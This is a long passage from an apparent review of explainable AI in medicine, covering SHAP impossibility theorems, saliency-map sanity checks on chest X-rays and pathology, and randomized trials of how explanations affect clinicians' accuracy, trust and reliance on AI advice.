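Supporters of causability propose adding it through the interface. Holzinger (2021), in *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine*, argues that a doctor should be able to ask why the cells in an image are smaller and closer together, or what would happen if they were slightly bigger. The software would answer with counterfactuals and arrange them in a graph that links the features. It would also derive a simple decision tree, which the doctor could study and correct.

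He uses the term multimodal causability for understanding a result that draws on several kinds of data, such as images, genetic tests and patient history. In the liver biopsy example, the pathologist had to ask about drinking because similar tissue changes also occur in people who drink little or no alcohol. An interface that explained only the slide would omit the drinking history needed to distinguish the two causes.

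Holzinger rejects Rudin's advice to use readable models, because hospitals would have to give up the methods that currently perform best. This objection is stronger for tissue slides than for tables of laboratory values, where readable models often perform about as well.

His proposal depends on mapping the network's internal features to concepts that doctors use. As evidence that this is possible, he cites a Toronto group whose network converted each of 840,000 image tiles into a list of 512 numbers. Some of these numbers correlated with tissue structures that people recognize. A correlation shows that the numbers contain information about a structure, but the network may not use that information in a particular prediction.

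The mapping is easiest when the output is a visible quantity. Plass and colleagues describe software for the Ki-67 index, the percentage of tumour cell nuclei that stain positive for a marker of cell growth. The software marks each nucleus as positive or negative, and the pathologist can click on mistakes to correct them. If it counts 50 positive nuclei out of 200, the index is 25%, and if she changes ten of those 50 to negative, the index falls to 20%. She can check the whole result without knowing how the network recognizes a nucleus.

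Their other example is a network that predicts survival in colorectal cancer. Experts who studied its results found that small groups of tumour cells near fat cells characterized some of the high-risk cases. Plass and colleagues say that independent studies would still have to confirm this feature's link with survival. Even a confirmed link would not show that the feature itself shortens patients' lives.

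Like the lactate counterfactual, answers to what-if questions describe the prediction, not the effect of a treatment. Holzinger, Langs and colleagues therefore also call for structural causal models, which specify which variables affect which others. Developers would have to build these models from medical knowledge and test them on patients.

Holzinger's 2021 article proposes such an interface but does not test it with doctors. Language models have since made it easier to build one that answers questions in conversation, but *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology*, a 2026 review, warns that fluent answers may still be post hoc or incorrect. It recommends testing whether clinicians notice failures and when they override the system, which satisfaction scores do not measure.

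## Mathematical results and computer tests of attribution methods

Researchers can test, without involving patients, whether heat maps and SHAP scores are faithful. They prove what the scores can reveal about a model, or change the model or its input in a known way and check whether the scores change too.

### What a SHAP score does not reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a feature's SHAP score does not show how a small change in that feature would affect the prediction. If a patient's lactate has a SHAP score of +10 percentage points, a doctor cannot conclude from this that a slightly higher lactate would raise the predicted risk or that a slightly lower one would reduce it.

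The simplest illustration uses invented models whose only input is lactate. Because there is only one input, its SHAP score is the patient's predicted risk minus the model's average prediction. Four different models all predict a risk of 30% for a patient whose lactate is 4 mmol/L.

| Model | Risk at 3.5 | Risk at 4 (the patient) | Risk at 4.5 | Average over all patients | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
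| A | 25% | 30% | 35% | 20% | +10 |
| B | 35% | 30% | 25% | 20% | +10 |
| C | 30% | 30% | 30% | 20% | +10 |
| D | 25% | 30% | 35% | 30% | 0 |

Near the patient's value, the predicted risk rises with lactate in model A, falls in B and stays the same in C, yet all three give the same score. Model D behaves like A near the patient but gives a score of zero, because it predicts higher risks for other patients. The score compares the patient with the average, but the doctor wanted to know how small changes from the patient's own value would affect the predicted risk.

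Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many inputs and to every attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness** (the local accuracy described earlier): the scores account for the whole difference from the average or baseline prediction.
- **Linearity:** if the model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Plain gradients, LIME and Grad-CAM are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them.

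The proof also assumes that the feature varies continuously around the patient's value and that the baseline includes cases outside the range in question. One training patient with a more distant lactate is enough. The type of model must also be flexible enough to behave in any chosen way near the patient and differently elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear regression does not. Given any behaviour near the patient and any score, the proof constructs a model that has both by adjusting its predictions for distant cases.

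The theorem describes the doctor's inference as a diagnostic test. The doctor uses the scores to decide between two possible behaviours of the model, such as a rising or a falling risk, and

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If a rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to detect a falling risk 80% of the time, it can be guaranteed to detect a rising risk no more than 20% of the time. Randomly guessing "falling" 80% of the time does as well. These are worst-case rates over all the models that a network could represent, so the theorem shows that the scores alone cannot guarantee better results than random guessing. It does not show that they mislead half the time in practice.

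The theorem rules out two common readings of SHAP scores and integrated gradients. A positive score does not imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues criticize an analysis of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results. The theorem hardly applies to these criteria, which are either in force or not, because it requires features with more than a few values. But the inference is still unsafe, because opposite effects can cancel. If a criterion adds 10 points in half of the orders in which the criteria can be added and subtracts 10 in the other half, its Shapley value is zero.

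Training might never produce the models constructed in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained on five tabular datasets and three datasets of small images, none of them clinical. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and used 20 cases to test whether the scores could predict how the output changes with one feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method performed close to chance, but the features there were single pixels, and doctors don't read heat maps one pixel at a time.

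### Asking a narrower question

Some questions about a model do have reliable answers. For a small enough change in one input, the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to it. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly with altered inputs. They give a formula for the chance of detecting that the output depends on a feature:

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

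Here n is the number of runs, δ is the range over which the feature varies, ε is the smallest change in output that matters, and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. The test never gives a false alarm, because it reports a dependence only after observing one. If the feature varies by 5%, a 1% change in output matters and L is 1, the bracket is 0.6, and five runs detect a dependence with 92% probability. For ten features that vary together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the same task takes about 20,000 runs, because the runs needed grow exponentially with the number of features.

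In the lactate example, software could calculate the patient's predicted risk at several lactate values and draw the curve, which is the individual conditional expectation plot described earlier. This plot would immediately distinguish models A, B and C.

Another solution is to score groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring each feature separately fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scoring whole groups can succeed. For the invented patient with low oxygen and high lactate, a group score could give the two findings together the 20 points that the Shapley values split between them.

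### Sanity checks for heat maps

With images, a more basic concern is whether a saliency map depends at all on what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of this.

1. Replace the network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output back to the input, and compare the maps before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if the map hardly changes, it cannot reflect what the original network learned.
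2. Shuffle the labels of the training images, train a new network until it has memorized the wrong labels, and compare its maps with those of the original network. If the labels were diagnoses and the maps stayed the same, the maps could not explain how an image relates to its diagnosis.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by the Grad-CAM map. Both methods produced maps that hardly changed when the network's weights were randomized and that resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training.

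With integrated gradients, randomizing the network's top layers scrambled the signs of the pixel scores, but a viewer could still recognize the bird from the test image in the map. Because each score also depends on the pixel's difference from the baseline, the original picture shows through even when the gradients are meaningless. A doctor who judged such a map by eye could easily think that the network had found the right structures.

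Later work made the results for individual methods less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. There, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and passed the check. If an image contains a single object, even a good map may look much like its outline, so the result depends on the images as well as the method. The checks remain useful because, as *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes, methods that do well on other measures can still fail them.

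### The same check on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) applied the weight test to eight methods in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They used one set of X-rays for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and another for pneumonia. A method passed if randomizing the weights changed its map at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray normally does.

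They also compared each map with the abnormal area that experts had marked. As a low baseline, they used an "average mask", which is the same for every patient and marks where abnormalities were most common in the other images. Finally, they trained the network a second time and measured how similar the two networks' maps were on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the pass mark. In the table, the first answer in each cell is for pneumothorax and the second is for pneumonia.

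| Method | Map changes with random weights | Locates the abnormality better than the average mask | Similar map after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No / yes | No / no | No / no |
| SmoothGrad (average over noisy copies of the image) | No / yes | No / no | No / no |
| Integrated gradients | No / no | No / no | No / no |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | No / yes | No / no | No / no |
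| Grad-CAM | Yes / yes | No / no | No / yes |
| XRAI (integrated gradients summed over regions) | No / no | Yes / yes | Yes / yes |
| Guided backpropagation | Yes / yes | No / no | No / yes |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Yes / yes | No / no | Yes / yes |

XRAI located the abnormalities best and gave the most repeatable maps, but it failed the weight test on both datasets because its maps were too similar to those from a network that had learned nothing. A user who chose a method by how sensible and stable its maps looked would probably still choose XRAI.

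Guided backpropagation passed in this study after failing in 2018. The two studies used different images and different pass marks, and X-rays of different patients look alike, which may have made the pass mark easier to reach. A single pass or fail is therefore weak evidence about a method in general. The retraining test is also hard to interpret, because two networks can reach the same accuracy using different features. Arun and colleagues accept that the maps from two such networks need not match.

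Networks trained specifically to mark abnormalities located them more accurately than every saliency method. On a measure of localization where 1 is perfect, XRAI scored 0.22 for pneumothorax and the specialized network scored 0.40. For pneumonia, the scores were 0.52 and 0.60. The comparison is unequal as a test of explanation because only the specialized networks were trained on experts' outlines. But it supports the practical advice from Arun and colleagues that hospitals should use a network built for localization when they want to know where an abnormality is.

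### How well heat maps match radiologists' marks

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed comparison of these methods with radiologists. It tested Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, integrated gradients, Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion on ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference. Three others outlined the same findings independently, which showed how closely human experts agree.

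Saporta and colleagues converted each heat map into an outline by keeping only its brighter part, and measured the overlap as

IoU = area inside both outlines / area inside at least one

IoU stands for intersection over union. If two outlines each enclose 100 pixels and share 50, their IoU is 50/150, or 0.33, so even good agreement can give a modest number. The second measure was the hit rate, the share of images in which the map's brightest pixel lies inside the reference outline. A map can score a hit even if its outline overlaps very little with the reference.

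Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods but still did worse than the second group of radiologists. In the July 2022 version of the preprint, its overlap was on average 26.6% lower than theirs and its hit rate 29.4% lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where overlap was 76.2% lower and the hit rate 65.9% lower. Findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places had the widest gaps. Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably contributes to this, since one cell can be larger than a small lesion.

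For two findings, the maps overlapped more with the reference than the radiologists did. One was consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), where the overlap was 56.1% higher. The maps' hit rate was not significantly higher for any finding.

Support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, show why overlap doesn't measure faithfulness. The network detected them very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest pixel in the Grad-CAM heatmap fell on the device in only 36% of images. The network may have relied on something that accompanies devices, or it may have used the device while Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong place. Saporta and colleagues say they cannot tell from their results whether the model or the method is at fault.

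A more recent review was more favourable, but its criteria were looser. *PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 paper on classifying lung disease, had clinicians rate 100 Grad-CAM maps for X-rays that the network had classified correctly. In their ratings, 95% of the maps at least partly matched the expected region. A partial match is much easier to achieve than a high IoU, and the review left out wrong classifications, the cases in which a doctor most needs a warning.

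### Scores for faithfulness

To measure faithfulness, researchers usually remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and observe how quickly the output falls. A common score is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = (1 / (K + 1)) × Σ [ f(x) − f(xₖ) ]

where f(x) is the original output, xₖ is the case after the removal of the k highest-ranked parts, and the sum runs from k = 0 to K. In the earlier example with a predicted risk of 55%, suppose an explanation ranks lactate first, oxygen second and age third. Removing them in that order lowers the risk to 25%, 15% and 10%. The total falls are 0, 30, 40 and 45 points, so the AOPC is 28.75. If another explanation ranks age first, lactate second and oxygen third, the risk goes to 50%, 20% and 10%, and the AOPC is 21.25. The first explanation is better by this measure because its top-ranked finding affects the output more.

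When a test removes regions of an image, software has to cover or blur them, and the output may fall because the network has never seen a picture with grey squares. Another test, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), avoids this by training a new network on the altered images, but that network may rely on different features from the one that needs explaining. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, point out that users of a closed product cannot retrain it. They add that explanations can seldom be compared directly with the features the model really uses, because for most real models nobody knows what those are.

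### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists about applying several explanation methods to the same prediction. Of these, 22 almost always did so, and 21 (84%) had often found that the methods disagreed. The participants worked in technology and finance, so these figures may not hold in medicine.

Most participants looked at the five to ten highest-ranked features. Krishna and colleagues therefore measure agreement as

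agreement = number of features in both top-k lists / k

Suppose SHAP ranks lactate, oxygen and creatinine highest for a patient, and LIME ranks oxygen, lactate and age highest. Two of the three features match, so the agreement is 0.67. If the features must also be in the same position, the agreement is zero. Krishna and colleagues tested six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

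Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. Integrated gradients and Shapley values, for example, can rank features differently because they define a contribution differently. But a doctor who sees only one ranking would not know that another method gives a different one.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, but methods that agree can still both be wrong. The methods do not always conflict on medical images. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a 2024 paper on tuberculosis screening, shows Grad-CAM and XRAI maps for ten X-rays and reports that they generally highlighted similar regions.

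A pathology study from 2026 found that the best method depends on the measure. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* compared five methods on three networks, using 2,847 small images in which pathologists had marked the cancer. These are the overlap scores for the network whose maps matched the marks best:

| Method | Mean IoU with pathologists' marks |
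|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 |
| LIME, averaged version | 0.49 |
| SHAP | 0.46 |
| LIME, square grid | 0.44 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 |

According to Yesil Science's summary *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (2026), SHAP had the highest faithfulness, with an AOPC of 0.61. The summary concludes that no single tool can offer both faithfulness and agreement with pathologists. The results do not support such a strong claim, because the difference in overlap between Grad-CAM++ and SHAP was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). SHAP also has an advantage on AOPC because it calculates its scores by removing parts of the image, and AOPC tests them the same way.

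The paper also found that the maps of more accurate networks matched the pathologists' marks better, with a correlation of 0.81 across 15 combinations of method and network. But those combinations include only three networks, too few to establish a general rule. There is even less evidence for models that analyze whole tissue slides. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* that hardly anyone has investigated whether these models' heat maps are valid, although researchers widely use the maps to check models and look for new signs of disease.

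### COVID-19 and the search for shortcuts

Supporters of attribution can reply that imperfect maps have still exposed serious faults. The best-known case is from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when several groups reported networks that detected the disease very accurately on chest X-rays. Many of the training collections took their COVID-19 images from different hospitals than their other images, so a network could score well by recognizing the hospital. *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined such networks with saliency maps. The maps often highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the letters technicians place on an X-ray to mark the left or right side. The networks were also much less accurate on X-rays from other hospitals.

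This success is compatible with the impossibility theorems. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that the scores for one case cannot guarantee a conclusion about the model. DeGrave and colleagues saw the same kind of marker repeatedly in maps for many patients, and they confirmed their suspicion with other evidence, including the drop in accuracy.

A developer can do the same. If the maps highlight a marker, the developer can cover it, run the network again and see whether the prediction changes, then collect new images or retrain. A false lead wastes only some time. Even occasional clues are useful. In the *PulmoX-Net* review, clinicians saw signs in 9% of the maps that the network had relied on an artifact.

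Saliency maps are more useful for finding reasons to distrust a model than for showing that it is reliable. A doctor with one patient has a single map and a few minutes, and usually cannot edit the image or retrain the network. If the map highlights a marker in the corner of the image, she has good reason to distrust the prediction, but she still does not know whether the patient has COVID-19. A highlighted lung is not a good reason to trust the prediction, because the network may have recognized the hospital from the contrast of the whole image.

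Radiologists and pathologists drew the reference outlines for several of these tests, but none of the tests measured how seeing a map changes a doctor's diagnosis. A doctor could still misread a faithful map, and a map that fails the weight test could happen to draw her attention to a lesion she had missed.

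## Experiments with clinicians

In a typical experiment, clinicians diagnose written cases alone, with a model's advice, and with the same advice plus an explanation. Some researchers take each clinician through all three conditions, while others assign a separate group to each condition. The researchers know the correct diagnoses and usually include some wrong advice. To measure the effect of the explanation, they have to compare advice with an explanation to advice without one, because a comparison with clinicians who had no AI would also include the effect of the advice.

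### What the experiments measure

Accuracy is the share of cases a clinician gets right. Confidence is how sure she says she is of her own diagnosis, and trust is how highly she rates the system. Appropriate reliance means following the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. If she tends to follow wrong advice, she shows automation bias.

These measures can change independently, and accuracy alone can hide a change in reliance. In a yes-or-no diagnosis, a clinician who rejects wrong advice is right, and one who rejects correct advice is wrong. Her accuracy is therefore

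accuracy = (1 − w) × a + w × r

where w is the share of the advice that is wrong, a is the share of correct advice she follows and r is the share of wrong advice she rejects. Suppose that a clinician who sees only the advice follows 87.5% of the correct advice and rejects 60% of the wrong advice. An explanation then makes all the advice more convincing, so she follows 95% of the correct advice but rejects only 30% of the wrong advice.

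| Share of advice that is wrong | Accuracy with advice alone | Accuracy with advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 92% |
| 20% | 82% | 82% |
| 40% | 77% | 69% |

The clinician behaves the same way in each row, but the explanation seems helpful, useless or harmful depending on how often the advice is wrong. A study that reported only the middle row would not show that she now follows wrong advice 70% of the time instead of 40%.

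Reliance is also hard to measure. Researchers often count how many of a clinician's diagnoses match the AI's advice, but the clinician would have made some of those diagnoses without it.

### Wrong advice with an obvious warning

Regulators have suggested in guidance that explanations could help clinicians catch a model's errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

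Participants judged two cases without AI and then six with a model's predictions. The predictions came from a standard model in three of the six cases and from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased in the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image-based explanations with the predictions and 231 to see only the predictions. Clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments without AI.

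| Model | Display | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Prediction only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard | Prediction and explanation | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased | Prediction only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | Prediction and explanation | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations did 2.3 points better than those who did not (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). That interval includes a benefit large enough to undo more than half of the 11.3-point loss, so the data do not quite show what Jabbour and colleagues conclude, that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. The data do make it very unlikely that the explanations prevented all of the harm.

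The researchers had meant the explanations to make the model's bias easy to see. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that they showed the biased model focusing entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness. Her team had expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the predictions. Accuracy fell mainly because of lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have.

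These clinicians had a patient to diagnose, whereas developers compare many saliency maps to look for faults. The clinicians were not radiologists, and the researchers acknowledge that other specialists might understand such explanations better.

### More confidence at about the same accuracy

With a heat map, the doctor has to work out what the model detected in a bright region. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a skin cancer system that instead names the features it finds, such as thick branched lines, and outlines where they are. Fourteen dermatologists had labelled these features in 3,611 images. The network predicts each feature and diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two features of melanoma, so it resembles the concept bottleneck models described earlier.

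In the experiment, 116 clinicians had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. They worked without AI in phase 1, with the system's diagnosis in phase 2, and with the diagnosis and an explanation of it in phase 3. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on melanomas and accuracy on moles.

| Measure | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (95% interval) | 66.2% (63.8 to 68.7) | 72.3% (70.2 to 74.3) | 73.2% (71.0 to 75.3) |
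| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The system's diagnosis alone improved clinicians' accuracy by about six points. The explanation added less than one point, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). But clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12% (interval 9% to 16%), and their trust in the system by 18% (14% to 22%). They also agreed with the system slightly more often. Their agreement with its wrong diagnoses rose by 4.8 points (−1.2 to 10.9), which may be due to chance.

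The trust ratings are weak evidence of whether the clinicians could tell good advice from bad. On average, they rated their trust at 7.55 when they agreed with the system and 4.8 when they disagreed. In phase 3 the system also displayed how certain each prediction was, but trust was practically the same for certain and uncertain predictions (6.95 and 6.96). Clinicians trusted the system slightly more when its reasons overlapped with the ones they had given (correlation 0.087).

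The design may also exaggerate the effect on confidence. Everyone saw the explanations last, on images they had already judged in phase 2, and a second look can make people more confident. Phase 3 also introduced the display of the system's certainty, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of that display from the effect of the reasons.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a later experiment in which 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images while researchers tracked their eye movements. Their balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations than with a standard AI system, a small but statistically significant gain. Their eyes fixed on more points when they disagreed with the system and when a lesion was complex, which the researchers interpret as greater mental effort. The two studies are compatible if explanations of this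 kind have a small benefit that an experiment can easily miss.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with the model's prediction. Adding SmoothGrad saliency maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

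### Step-by-step rationales for radiologists

The largest benefit appeared in a trial of written explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomized 101 US radiologists to four groups. All diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, each with a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. They typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. Three groups saw output that GPT-4 had generated in advance, including its mistakes.

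- **Short answer:** one diagnosis with little or no explanation.
- **Differential diagnosis:** five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a brief justification.
- **Step-by-step rationale:** one diagnosis with the reasoning that led to it.

| Group | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | – | – |
| Short answer | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
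| Differential diagnosis | 30 | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for all five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step rationale | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

The radiologists with step-by-step rationales did 7.2 points better than those with short answers (interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points better than those with differential diagnoses (3.2 to 16.3). Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning, which they say helped the radiologists decide when to follow the model and when to override it. Their figures on how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's only partly support this:

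| Group | Matched when GPT-4 was right | Matched when GPT-4 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Differential diagnosis (first on the list) | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step rationale | 91% to 94% | 30% |

(The ranges separate cases in which GPT-4's explanation was correct from those in which it was not.)

When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who read its reasoning gave its diagnosis far less often than those who saw a list of five diagnoses, but about as often as those who saw a short answer with almost no explanation. The reasoning's advantage over the short answer came from the cases in which GPT-4 was right. LMU München's press release, *Medizinische Diagnosen*, warns that terse answers and bare lists can encourage misplaced trust. The trial supports the warning about lists but not the one about terse answers. The 30% figure rests on only four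 cases, because GPT-4 was right in the other 16.

The groups received different advice as well as different explanations. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right with step-by-step reasoning and 15 with the short answer. That one case equals five percentage points of accuracy, a large part of the 7.2-point difference.

Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct, the step-by-step group remained ahead. They then kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. Accuracy was 94% with step-by-step rationales, 96% with the differential diagnosis and 90% with the short answer, and the benefit of the step-by-step format was no longer significant. They point out that this restriction removes the cases in which AI support made the most difference. It also leaves fewer cases,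 which makes a real benefit harder to detect. The trial is therefore good evidence that step-by-step output led to better diagnoses than the alternatives, but weaker evidence that reading the reasons was responsible.

Even an unfaithful rationale could help, because a radiologist can check the findings it mentions against the scan. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses hinders people instead, because it may seem complete and discourage them from thinking of others. Radiologists in all three groups rated the AI about equally helpful.

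### Correct advice that doctors reject

GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists in the trial. Some radiologists must therefore have shown under-reliance, the opposite of automation bias, by replacing GPT-4's correct diagnoses with wrong ones of their own.

Clinicians also lost more accuracy by rejecting correct AI advice than by accepting wrong advice in a trial on bleeding in the brain, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes the trial. Fifty expert radiologists and 75 novices, who included other physicians and trainees, each reviewed 50 CT scans of the head without AI, with a plain prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. The advice was right for 80% of the scans.

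This does not necessarily mean that they were better at spotting wrong advice. A reader who receives correct advice on 40 scans and wrong advice on ten might reject 15% of the correct advice and accept 40% of the wrong advice. She would then wrongly reject advice six times and wrongly accept it only four times, because she received less wrong advice.

Correct predictions with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI (interval 1.49 to 2.28). A reader who is right 80% of the time alone would be right about 88% of the time with them. This estimate excludes scans with wrong advice and doesn't separate out the annotations' effect, since a correct prediction would probably have helped without them. Clinicians' confidence also rose, and they rated annotated predictions as more useful than plain ones. Reading time fell by only about two seconds per scan,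 which could be due to chance.

Access to a good model is not enough for doctors to use it well. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases. Half of the physicians had a language model in addition to their usual resources. Their median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76%, compared with 74% for the other physicians, and the difference was not significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The trial did not compare types of explanation, so it cannot show whether a better explanation would have persuaded physicians to accept the model's answers.

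### When outcomes contradict the advice

A model's results might reveal that it is wrong when an explanation does not. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 223 physicians decided whether to give an experimental drug to 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. After each decision, the physician saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because recovery rates were the same in both groups.

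This study tested advice without explanations. The physicians saw only the labels and learned nothing about how the AI had produced them. The judgments of effectiveness in the table use a scale from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with and without the drug | 70% and 20% | 70% and 70% |
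| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Judged effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct answer for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In Experiment 1, many patients labelled as having low sensitivity missed a treatment that would have helped them. In Experiment 2, the physicians believed that a useless drug worked, and that it worked better in the patients the AI had labelled as highly sensitive.

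Acting on the labels made it harder for physicians to notice that the labels were wrong. In Experiment 2, an average physician treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 recover. Of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients, she treated about 11 and saw about 8 recover. A physician who only counted recoveries after treatment would conclude that the label was right. To discover that the drug had no effect, she would have had to compare recovery rates in treated and untreated patients, and only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients went untreated.

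Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have been reasonable to defer to the labels, because they knew nothing else about the disease and had no reason to suspect that the system was unreliable. That could excuse their treatment decisions, but it excuses their judgments of effectiveness less well, because they made those after seeing 60 outcomes. The experiment also does not show that AI labels have a special influence, because an earlier version with members of the public had similar results, and its instructions did not present the labels as coming from an AI.

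### Accuracy and ratings across studies

Several of these studies allow a direct comparison between explained and plain advice:

| Study | Explanation | Difference in accuracy from plain advice (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, standard model | Image-based | +1.5 |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased model | Image-based | +2.3 (−2.7 to 7.2) |
| Chanda and colleagues | Named and outlined features | +0.9, not significant |
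| Eye-tracking study of 76 dermatologists | Detailed, specific to skin lesions | +2.8, significant |
| Study of 35 neurosurgeons | SmoothGrad map | +0.8, not significant |
| Spitzer and colleagues, differential diagnosis | Five diagnoses with brief reasons | −2.5 |
| Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step | Written rationale | +7.2 (0.3 to 14.2) |

The differences in the rows for the standard model and the differential diagnosis are one estimate minus another, and both estimates have wide intervals. Most of the differences are positive but small, and only two are clearly distinguishable from chance. These are selected studies, so they cannot show how often explanations help in general.

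There is even less evidence that explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice. Their benefit with the biased respiratory model was uncertain, and if anything, they increased agreement with wrong melanoma diagnoses. When GPT-4 was wrong, step-by-step rationales did no better than short answers.

Ratings are a poor substitute for these measurements. In the melanoma study, trust and confidence rose while accuracy hardly changed, and in the radiology trial, accuracy differed between the groups but perceived helpfulness did not. Much of the favourable evidence for explanations still consists of ratings. Only eight studies in the imaging review (15.7%) were judged to be at low risk of bias. In one of the eight, a survey of 97 clinicians, respondents gave Grad-CAM maps high ratings for understandability and trust. Another randomly assigned 118 people who were not medical experts to one of three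 kinds of explanation, and counterfactual images did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction.

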